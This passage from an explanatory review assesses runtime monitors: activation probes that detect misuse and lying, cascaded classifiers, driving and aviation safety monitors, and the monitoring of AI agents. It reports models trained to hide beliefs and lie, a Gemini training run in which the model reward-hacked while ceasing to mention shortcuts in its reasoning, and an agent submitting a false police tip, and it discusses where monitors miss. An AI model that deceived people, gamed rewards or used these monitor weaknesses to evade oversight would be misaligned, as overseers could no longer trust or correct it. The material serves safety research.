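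Running a probe on live traffic still takes some engineering. Software that serves language models processes tokens from many users' requests together, so a monitor must track which activations belong to which request. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a system that does this. It also lets operators set a time limit for each probe and choose whether to allow or block a response when the probe fails. Small numerical differences between computing setups seem to matter less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes and found such differences harmless for probes that read a fixed prompt.

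### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the researchers removed those in which telltale words revealed the answer. The probes read activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B.

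The test data came from six other datasets, including medical transcripts and mental-health conversations. On average, the best probes scored a high-stakes conversation above a low-stakes one in more than 91% of comparisons. But with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model that read the text caught 55%.

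Real traffic would probably be harder to classify than the test sets, because McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous conversations from them. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so the probe may have learned to match how GPT-4o applies the label "high-stakes". The researchers checked some of the labels by hand and found substantial agreement with GPT-4o.

Single words could mislead the probe. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an "emergency exit" as high-stakes, and changed its answer when the researchers removed the word "emergency". The probe improved when the researchers added 32 training examples from the setting where it would run, and with more examples it outperformed the best language model. The researchers did not give the language models the same extra training, so this comparison favours the probe.

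The number of training examples a probe needs depends on the property it detects. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), researchers cut the training set from 590 examples to 80. Probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies lost a few percentage points in pairwise comparisons, while a probe for whether the assistant had followed the user's instruction lost up to 21 points.

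### Long inputs

A probe can also fail because the text is much longer than its training examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes learned only from short prompts. The researchers then tested them on prompts that included whole code repositories, with the harmless ones averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text as a separate monitor:

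| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary coding | False alarms, harmless security questions | False alarms, long inputs | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.05% | 11.41% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.07% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Highest-score probe | 1.12% | 6.04% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Sliding-window attention probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
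| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack in a long input because the harmless code outweighed the harmful request. The highest-score probe was prone to false alarms on long inputs. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of causing a false alarm. The sliding-window probe avoids most errors of both kinds by averaging over only ten tokens at a time.

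Training an attention probe on long inputs also worked, but it took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones. Combining the scores better was therefore almost as useful as better data, and took much less compute. It helped less with conversations that become harmful over several turns, where the sliding-window probe missed 26% of attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%.

### When harmful messages are rare

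Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as much weight as missed attacks when they set the thresholds, because attacks are very rare. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of harmful messages with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A second check then examines every alarm. It keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, independently of the probe's errors. For a million messages, the counts are:

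| | Harmful | Harmless | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Alarms from the probe | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Alarms after the second check | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |

The second check makes the alarms far more useful, but it discards about ten of the harmful messages that the probe caught. At the 43% detection rate from the high-stakes test, only 0.4% of the probe's alarms would be real.

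This improvement depends on the second check not repeating the probe's false alarms. If both react to words such as "emergency", the second check might keep 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%. About 2,000 would then remain, and only 4% of the final alarms would be real.

Shared misses are less of a problem in this arrangement. If the second check misses the same five of 100 harmful messages as the probe, plus five others, the two together catch 90, compared with an average of 85.5 when their misses are independent. Shared misses matter more when either check can raise the final alarm on its own. Two checks with these detection rates would then miss one harmful message in 200 if their misses were independent, but one in 20 if they shared misses in this way.

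### Cheap checks before costly ones

A cascade uses a check that takes little compute to decide which cases need one that takes more. Cunningham and colleagues built one at Anthropic to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its probe reads activations from all of the model's layers and updates its score as the model writes, so the system can stop a response partway through.

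The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often starts harmlessly. To avoid teaching the probe that such openings are harmful, the researchers give each position in the text a training weight proportional to e^z, where z is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens. If z is −3 at one position and 2 at another, the first gets 0.7% of their combined weight. Averaging also limits the effect of odd tokens, since one token with a score of 20 among fifteen with −2 gives an average of about −0.6.

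When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, reads the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", which usually means that a system's decisions are recorded without affecting users. The probe sent 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the final flag rate was 0.05%.

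At these rates, 55,000 of every million queries go to the second stage and 500 are ultimately flagged. The flag rate alone does not show how many flags are correct. If 1 query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught all of them, 400 of the 500 flags would be false.

The clearest benefit is lower computation. The system needs about a fortieth as much as an earlier classifier that read every exchange, and an eighth as much as a two-stage system without a probe. The system without a probe flagged slightly less traffic, at 0.036%.

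The evidence on robustness is weaker. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one way to get detailed answers to most of a set of dangerous questions. At the rate they had found such weaknesses in Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers, they would have found about four, but the difference could be chance. Any monitor may also make more errors when people try to evade it than it does on ordinary data.

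Anthropic's results also provide some evidence about shared errors. On the testers' attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's scores than two text-reading classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone. Because these exchanges were attempted attacks, they provide more evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms. In the traffic test, the final decision kept less than 1% of the queries that the probe had passed on, so most of the probe's false alarms were dropped. But a strict threshold can always achieve this by allowing more misses.

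Other cascades accept the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and use the costly check only for scores in between. Kramár and colleagues found that such a cascade made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations with scores closest to the median to the costly check. This works on their test sets, where half the conversations are high-stakes, because the median lies between the two groups. In real traffic, where almost everything is harmless, the median would be the score of a typical harmless message, so the cascade would send typical harmless messages to the costly check instead of uncertain ones.

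Cunningham and colleagues stated in January 2026 that their system, which uses probes, guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same month, Kramár and colleagues reported that their findings had informed the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. Both sets of probes are meant to detect misuse by people.

### Harm or topic

A probe trained to detect misuse may partly detect the topic of a conversation. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik et al., 2025) examined 11 language models and found that a linear boundary could separate the activations for different scientific topics. So if most of the harmful training examples are about hacking, a probe can do well in training by detecting that topic.

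Researchers test whether a probe detects only the topic of a request by using "hard negatives", harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. In the Gemini study, these included questions about how a well-known past data breach happened. The sliding-window probe raised false alarms on 6.71% of such questions, almost ten times its rate on ordinary coding requests. It clearly detects more than topic, because it let the other 93% through, but people who work in security would get far more false alarms than other users. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on these questions, so the problem is not specific to monitors that read activations. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers they compared it with.

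Another control checks whether activations add any information to the visible text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) compares three monitors for each task, using the text, the activations, or both. The text monitors are deliberately strong, and some include forecasts from a language model. If the combined monitor does no better than the text monitor, the probe may still save money, but it has not provided new information about what the model will do.

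An operator who uses a probe to detect misuse may not care why it works as long as it makes few errors, because anyone can read a flagged request and judge whether it asks for help with an attack. The reason matters much more when the probe is meant to detect that the model is lying, because people often can't tell that from the text alone.

### Probes for strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the best-known probe for deception in 2025. They placed each factual statement after an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and trained the probe to distinguish the activations in the two cases. The probe flags a new response if its average score over the tokens exceeds a threshold, which is set to allow alarms on 1% of ordinary responses.

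In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute. The original study reported a detection rate of at least 96% at 1% false alarms. But the published code set the threshold so that 1% of individual tokens exceeded it, rather than 1% of responses. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate on the role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

Cooney and colleagues then compared lies that models tell because of a prompt with lies that they tell because of training. For the second kind, they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of giving wrong answers to maths questions. The table includes their own "did you lie?" probe, which reads the activations when the model answers that question. The third detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated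 questions instead of its activations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers let through, so guessing gives 50%. The figures are medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Correct comparisons, prompted lies | Correct comparisons, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 85% | 52% | 91% | 75% |
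| "Did you lie?" probe | 81% | 65% | 87% | 75% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 93% | 62% |

Both probes still scored lies above honest answers more often than chance, but the threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated the two well. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 1%, the first probe's balanced accuracy of 52% would mean that it caught only 5% of the lies.

To test whether training caused the drop, the researchers prompted the model to produce the same behaviour as in the gender experiment, instead of training it to. The "did you lie?" probe reached 85% balanced accuracy, which suggests that training caused its weaker results. The Goldowsky-Dill probe stayed at 50%, so it could not detect this kind of lie even without the training.

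A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 82%, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They conclude that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but might still be useful as one of several tools for examining it.

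### What counts as a lie

A detection rate is reliable only if the examples used to measure it are labelled correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive.

A model may make false statements without aiming to mislead anyone. For example, if developers train it to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, it may have learned only a response to the name. A detector that catches these false statements might fail on a model that plans its deception.

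The model may also be playing a role. In one test, a prompt told the model it was a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a scene that described the agent's posture and expression, as in a novel. When the researchers asked it who would probably write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. It is unclear whether writing such a scene is an attempt to deceive anyone.

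A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. They suggest that the prompt had really changed Gemini's beliefs about its identity. A test that labels "I am Qwen" as a lie could then penalise a probe for correctly classifying the statement as honest.

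Some labels are wrong simply because the test's answer key is wrong. One widely used test labels an answer a lie if the model answers a question about dangerous knowledge correctly in a neutral setting but incorrectly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check these examples, and it disagreed with the stated correct answer in 34% of those labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. The checking model can also make mistakes, but when the researchers spot-checked the underlying questions, they found a similarly high error rate.

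Cooney and colleagues tested their own models for the hidden belief using tasks that didn't ask about it. One model denied knowing the user's gender but used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentences into French. On such indirect questions, the two versions of the gender model behaved as intended in 60% and 78% of cases. This behaviour is better evidence of a belief than the denial alone, but relying on it limits the test to beliefs that show up somewhere in the model's behaviour, which may also be easier for a probe to detect.

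### Controls for other explanations

Even with correct labels, a probe may respond to something that accompanies lying rather than to lying itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models factual questions while they played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The false answers came from the characters and the true ones from the ordinary assistant, so a probe could score well just by detecting which instructions the model had received.

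As a control, the researchers placed both answers after the same character's instructions. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong one followed it. For example, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows how often each probe rated the true answer as more truthful than the false one for Llama-3.3-70B:

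| Probe | Different instructions | Same instructions | True answer breaks a formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest or dishonest instructions | 86% | 44% | 17% |
| "Did you lie?" | 90% | 33% | 14% |
| DolusChat | 91% | 90% | 3% |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The first two probes fell below chance when the instructions were the same, so much of their apparent success probably came from differences in the instructions. The DolusChat probe hardly changed. Its training data paired honest and dishonest answers to identical instructions, so it could not have learned to rely on such differences. But it almost always gave the better score to a wrong answer in the right format, which suggests that it detects whether the model followed its instructions.

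The character test also depends on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, even when the model is playing a part. Someone who does not regard role-play as lying could argue that a probe should track the character's beliefs. The formatting test is easier to interpret because "[11]" is wrong whichever character the model plays.

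The new probe learned from simple facts, including questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer, so following instructions was no longer a sign of truth in those examples. This explains the perfect score on the formatting test, which checks for the confusion that the training was designed to remove. The result for the characters is stronger evidence, because the training data contained none of them.

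A probe that passes known controls may still respond to other misleading signals. On Google's Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the formatting test and two other controls. But when both answers followed the same character's instructions, it rated the true answer as more truthful in only 17% of comparisons. The researchers conclude that other misleading signals probably remain unidentified.

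### One probe for each kind of lie

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, measured how well probes transfer between kinds of lie. They trained a linear probe on general examples of honest and deceptive answers and tested it on four other situations. They then trained new probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half. The table shows how often each probe scored a lie above an honest answer, for a layer about two-thirds of the way through a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters:

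| Situation | General probe | Probe trained on the same situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity | 84% | 100% |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 56% | 100% |
| Choosing wrong answers to harmful questions | 31% | 82% |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 13% | 95% |

A figure of 13% is worse than guessing, because the general probe usually scored the honest answers as more deceptive. More complex probes did not solve the problem. The last column shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups within each situation, but that information may not be about lying, because a probe trained on one situation can use any feature that correlates with the labels there. The probes trained on single situations also read the activations after a follow-up question about deception, while the general probe did not.

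*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes for different types of deception. Its comparison includes an "oracle" that picks the best probe for each test set after seeing the results. An operator has to choose in advance and would probably do worse. Running all the probes at once avoids the choice but adds false alarms. If ten probes each have an independent false-alarm rate of 1%, at least one will raise an alarm on 9.6% of honest answers. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each probe would need a rate of about 0.1%, and the stricter thresholds would make each probe miss more lies.

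## Whole systems in simulation and in service

A probe that detects 95% of harmful messages prevents harm only if someone or something acts on its alarms in time, and the same is true of a monitor in a car. To find out whether a monitor makes a system safer, engineers have to compare the harm with and without it. That comparison requires the whole system, including the learned component, the monitor, the fallback and their operating environment.

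### From failures to harm

If every failure that the monitor misses causes harm, and the monitor itself never causes any, then

harm rate = component failure rate × probability that the monitor misses, given a failure

Suppose a car's network fails dangerously on 1 trip in 1,000 and the monitor misses 10% of these failures. The car then causes harm on 1 trip in 10,000. Engineers retrain the network, and it now fails on only 1 trip in 5,000. If the monitor still missed 10% of failures, the harm rate would fall to 1 in 50,000. But if it misses 40% of the remaining failures, the harm rate is 1 in 12,500, so a fivefold drop in network failures makes the car only 1.25 times safer.

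The miss probability can rise like this even though nobody has changed the monitor. Suppose it detects every failure that involves a large obstacle and none that involves a small one. For every million trips, the counts might be:

| | Failures caught | Failures missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| After retraining | 120 | 80 | 40% |

Retraining mostly removed failures that the monitor would have caught anyway. The car became safer only because 20 of the missed failures also disappeared. A higher share of missed failures therefore makes the car less safe only if retraining also increases their number, for example because the network has learned to drive faster where small obstacles are common.

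The formula also leaves out harm that the monitor causes. If the monitor raises 10,000 false alarms in a million trips, and 1% of them cause another car to rear-end this one, it adds 100 collisions. After retraining, the car would cause harm on 180 trips per million with the monitor and 200 without it, so the monitor would hardly be worth having.

### A better controller and a less effective monitor

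*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test whether training a controller can weaken a separate monitor. A neural network drove the car directly from sensor data that did not include lidar. The monitor used lidar and had no learned parts. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an obstacle, and triggered emergency braking when the remaining distance became too short.

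The researchers saved five versions of the network during training and tested each in 2,400 scenarios. These combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. Each test had two parts:

1. The network drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination, while the simulator recorded its actions.
2. The simulator replayed the same drive with the monitor running. The monitor's alarms could trigger the brakes only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash.

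Replaying the drive gives a direct comparison because it tests the monitor on the same crash that would have happened without it. In an ordinary second run, an early false alarm could slow the car down, and the dangerous situation might never arise.

The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth, which was the last. A "miss" includes crashes in which the monitor detected the obstacle but braked too late. The miss rates are calculated from the published shares of crashes prevented.

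| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Crashes missed, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 24% → 43% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 27% → 46% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 25% → 40% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 26% → 40% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

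At every traffic level, the later network was safer than the earlier one when driving alone, but less safe when combined with the monitor. With twice as many vehicles, it crashed 26% less often than the earlier network without the monitor and 18% more often with it. The monitor still prevented more than half of every version's crashes, but the later network must have caused more of the crashes that this monitor could not prevent. The published results do not sort the crashes by type, so they do not show how the network's driving had changed.

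If the monitor's performance were the same with version 5 as with version 2, version 5 would have 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic levels. The simulation gave 0.174, so a prediction based on version 2 would have been 39% too low.

Terrosi and colleagues do not expect their numbers to apply to real cars. The best version of the network still crashed about once every two or three kilometres, and all five versions came from a single training process. The researchers offer the result as proof that the effect can occur and do not estimate how common it is. The difference in normal traffic is small enough to be due to chance, though it runs in the same direction at the other three levels. The car with the monitor did become safer over the whole of training, starting from an average of 0.256 crashes per kilometre with the first version.

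The design also favours the monitor, because its false alarms could not cause a crash. With version 2 in normal traffic, the monitor raised an alarm at 0.7% of the steps where none was needed. At ten steps a second, that is about four steps a minute. Some of these alarms were early warnings of real danger, because the researchers counted any alarm more than two seconds before a crash as false. But a car that braked hard for all of them would be unusable, and other drivers might well run into it.

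Terrosi and colleagues argue that the network and the monitor must be tested together for each new version. A good result for the new network, combined with an old result for the monitor, is not enough. This retesting is expensive because developers retrain learned components often.

### Training that changes the monitored signal

In the driving simulation, training changed which failures occurred, but the lidar readings were as reliable as before. Training can also affect the signal that a monitor reads. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using a monitor's alarms to train the controller would make the monitor even less effective. A training run at Google offers some evidence from language models.

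Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. One such sign is a plan to "reward hack", which means taking a shortcut such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

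During the run, features of the model's solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common, while words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who tracked only the words would have concluded that the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The formula for harm shows how these changes combine. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the change in its solutions. A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the written reasoning would miss the rest, about 11 at the start and 46 at the end. The number of missed shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, although the total rose by only about a quarter.

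Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the silence. But the run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

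Developers can avoid this problem by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, which is Google's policy. But the signal can also be weak for other reasons. The LessWrong post points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, scores very highly on a test of how well a model can control the content of its reasoning. The test did not exist when Google released the model, so nobody knew this at the time.

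A monitor that checks results does not depend on the model's written reasoning, so the same penalty would not hide a program that fails a new set of tests. Probes fall between monitors of reasoning and monitors of results. Developers do not ask the model to produce particular activations, but training still changes them, and the lie-detection experiments by Cooney and colleagues suggest that this can make a probe less accurate. Google's run did not test whether a penalty based on a probe's score would have the same effect as one based on the text.

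### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The clearest field evidence that a monitor can save lives comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which has no learned component. The US Air Force began to equip F-16 fighters with it in 2014. It is meant for when the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Pilots can lose consciousness in a tight turn because the acceleration drives blood from the brain.

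The system continuously calculates the path the aircraft would take if it started to pull up now, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. When the aircraft is about to lose its last chance of clearing the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the pilot recovered.

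By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. These cases are persuasive evidence that the monitor reduced harm, even without a comparison group, because an aircraft diving towards the ground with an unconscious pilot will almost certainly crash.

Many of the difficulties with learned components do not arise here. The rule is easy to write, because "do not hit the ground" depends on position, speed and terrain, all of which the aircraft can measure or look up even if the pilot is unconscious. The fallback is a simple manoeuvre that works in almost any situation where the rule applies. A car that has to recognise pedestrians has none of these advantages.

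The designers also ranked avoiding collisions below doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, which reduces false alarms because a pilot who intends to pull up will usually have done so by then. It can wait this long only because the recovery starts automatically and its length is predictable.

However, a count of successes does not give a miss rate, which would also require the number of dives in which the system should have acted but did not, or acted too late. The count also excludes dangers that the rule does not cover, such as collisions with other aircraft.

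### A learned runway tracker

NASA and Boeing have applied a similar arrangement to a neural network. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes a monitor for an uncrewed aircraft that taxis along a runway. A network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to that line, and a conventional program steers accordingly. If the monitor detects a problem, a switch replaces the network with a fallback, which might estimate the position from speed and direction, or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator.

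The researchers first ran the aircraft many times in the X-Plane flight simulator to find suitable rules for the monitor. A run failed if the aircraft strayed too far from the centre line. With a limit of 40 feet (12.2 m), about half of the runs in one experiment succeeded, and runs that started to the left of the line did much better than those that started to the right. The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm, because the training images were bright and the aircraft's own shadow appeared in the picture in the afternoon.

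They also placed a black square over different parts of the image to imitate dirt on the lens. The square made little difference in many places, but near the horizon and close to the front wheel it could cause the aircraft to fail. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only if the dirt covers a sensitive area and stays there. This is a good way to reduce the false alarms typical of novelty monitors, which would react to any dirt.

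Other rules use temporal logic. One raises an alarm if the heading error exceeds 10° and does not fall to 8° or less within about ten seconds. The delay prevents alarms over brief errors that the steering program can correct, but the aircraft can drift sideways in the meantime. At 5 m/s, the highest taxiing speed that another rule permits, a heading error of 10° produces a sideways drift of about 0.87 m every second, or 8.7 m in ten seconds. Even if the aircraft started on the centre line, it would then be only 3.5 m from the 40-foot limit.

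This rule also relies on the network's own estimate of the heading, so it cannot detect an error in that estimate. The checks for brightness and dirt use the image directly, so they might still detect what caused the error. He and colleagues note that a more realistic version would add signals such as satellite positioning and runway maps.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, a later study by He and Schumann, adds a second network. One network is slightly biased on one side of the centre line, and the other makes large errors far out on the opposite side. When the active network no longer meets its requirements, the monitor checks whether the other can take over, and uses the fallback only if the other network can't. This keeps the aircraft moving more of the time, but a dark image could affect both networks at once. The system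 must also avoid sudden changes in steering when it switches, and must not flip back and forth between the networks.

He and Schumann relate this design to guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published in 2021 for systems with a low level of autonomy. The guidance requires an applicant to assess the safety of the whole system and provide measurable guarantees that the network works on new data. The applicant must also judge whether the evidence about the network's training and explainability is sufficient and, if not, add measures to reduce the remaining risk. A monitor with a fallback can be one such measure.

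The monitor then partly makes up for missing evidence about the network, so its miss rate matters more. Under ASTM F3269, an industry standard for this architecture, engineers treat the network's output as untrusted and certify the monitor separately, as ordinary software. Separate certification can show that the monitor applies its rules correctly. But the share of failures the monitor catches also depends on the network, as the driving simulation showed, so engineers can't certify that share without testing the two together.

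Both studies took place in a simulator. They show that engineers can build such a monitor, derive its rules from systematic tests and run it with little extra computation. They do not report how many failures the monitor missed, or how often the aircraft left the safe area with and without it, so it is still unknown whether the monitor reduces harm.

### Detection without braking in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in its 2019 report:

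| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected an object and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Changed the classification several times, between vehicle, bicycle and other |
| 1.2 s | Recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | Sounded a warning and began to slow the car |
| 0 s | Hit the pedestrian at about 63 km/h |

The system detected Herzberg when the car was about 100 m away, roughly four times the distance it needed to stop. But the software discarded her earlier positions every time it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily into the car's path.

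Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they were concerned that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the operator had been looking at a phone.

By then it was too late to avoid the collision, but the delay still mattered. When the delay began, the car was 23 m from Herzberg and moving at about 19 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s², the limit in Uber's software, would have required 26 m to stop. Immediate braking at this rate would have slowed the car to about 6.5 m/s (23 km/h) by the time it reached her, ignoring the short time that brakes take to build up force. A collision at that speed is far less likely to be fatal. The timing condition from the braking example applies here, with the delay included in the detection time.

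The car also had a separate monitor, Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it whenever that system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with the braking active, varying how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and slowed to less than 16 km/h before impact in the other three. Volvo was testing its own braking system, but this is the right kind of test because it compares the outcome of the same event with and without the monitor.

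A single crash cannot show how often such delays cause harm or how many rear-end collisions they prevent. The Tempe crash does show that a detection rate can be a poor measure of safety, because a test of perception alone might have counted detecting a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before a collision as a success.

### AI agents

AI agents are language models that act through tools such as web browsers and programming environments. They can complete a harmful action in a single step and may leave little visible trace of it. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called unacceptable.

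The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. But after two months, even the fastest fallback could not have helped. To prevent the tip, a monitor would have had to check the form before the model sent it. Later detection can still limit the damage, because it lets the developer warn those affected and look for similar cases.

One incident isn't enough to estimate a miss rate, because the known cases are the ones Anthropic eventually found, and nobody can count the undiscovered ones. In aviation and driving, a crash usually makes a serious failure obvious, but a plausible false tip may never attract attention.

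OpenAI has worked on how to respond after a monitor raises an alarm. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out several layers of protection, including sandboxes that isolate a model from outside systems, monitoring, and safeguards that block actions. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any model running on the company's research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is also designed to stop output if it breaks down itself, so that a fault cannot leave a model running without control.

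An earlier alert at OpenAI did not lead to the expected stop, according to *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026), a report on a French technology site. An alarm that nobody acts on has the same effect as a miss, so it belongs in the miss probability used to calculate the harm rate.

The 35 seconds start at the decision to intervene, so they exclude the time needed to notice the problem and reach that decision. In the police case, detection and reporting together took about five million seconds, so a faster stop would have made no difference. Even with immediate detection, a model that writes 100 tokens a second can produce 3,500 in 35 seconds, enough for several commands or a completed web form.

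A limit of 35 seconds is much more useful against harm that builds up over minutes or hours, such as an agent gradually gaining access to another company's network, than against actions that take effect at once. For those actions, developers need a check that holds each one until the monitor approves it, as a shield does. OpenAI states the limit as a property of its system. The figure is good evidence of how fast a stop can be, but not of how much harm the stops have prevented.

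Detection may be getting harder. Developers typically use one advanced model to review another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In its tests of models before release, the institute found that several of the properties that make this review possible are weakening. A monitor that worked well on last year's agents may therefore miss more on this year's, as in the driving simulation, where the same lidar monitor did worse with a more capable network.

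### Why proof from the field is slow

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of failures, engineers need 59 failures without a miss, as in the calibration example. For a limit of 1%, they need 299 real failures without a miss, because a monitor that misses 1% has just under a 5% chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of catching them all. If the monitor misses one, they need 473 failures in total, and if it misses two, they need 628.

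Even if the F-16 system had made 12 saves without a miss, this would show only that its miss rate was below about 22%. The individual cases are convincing evidence that the system saves pilots, but there are too few to measure how reliably it does so.

Failures take longer to collect as a component improves. If a car's network fails on 1 trip in 1,000, a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day needs 300 days to produce 300 failures. If retraining reduces the rate to 1 in 5,000, the same fleet needs more than four years. Retraining can also change which failures occur, so engineers cannot simply add the old failures to the new ones, and a company that updates its network every month would never collect enough.

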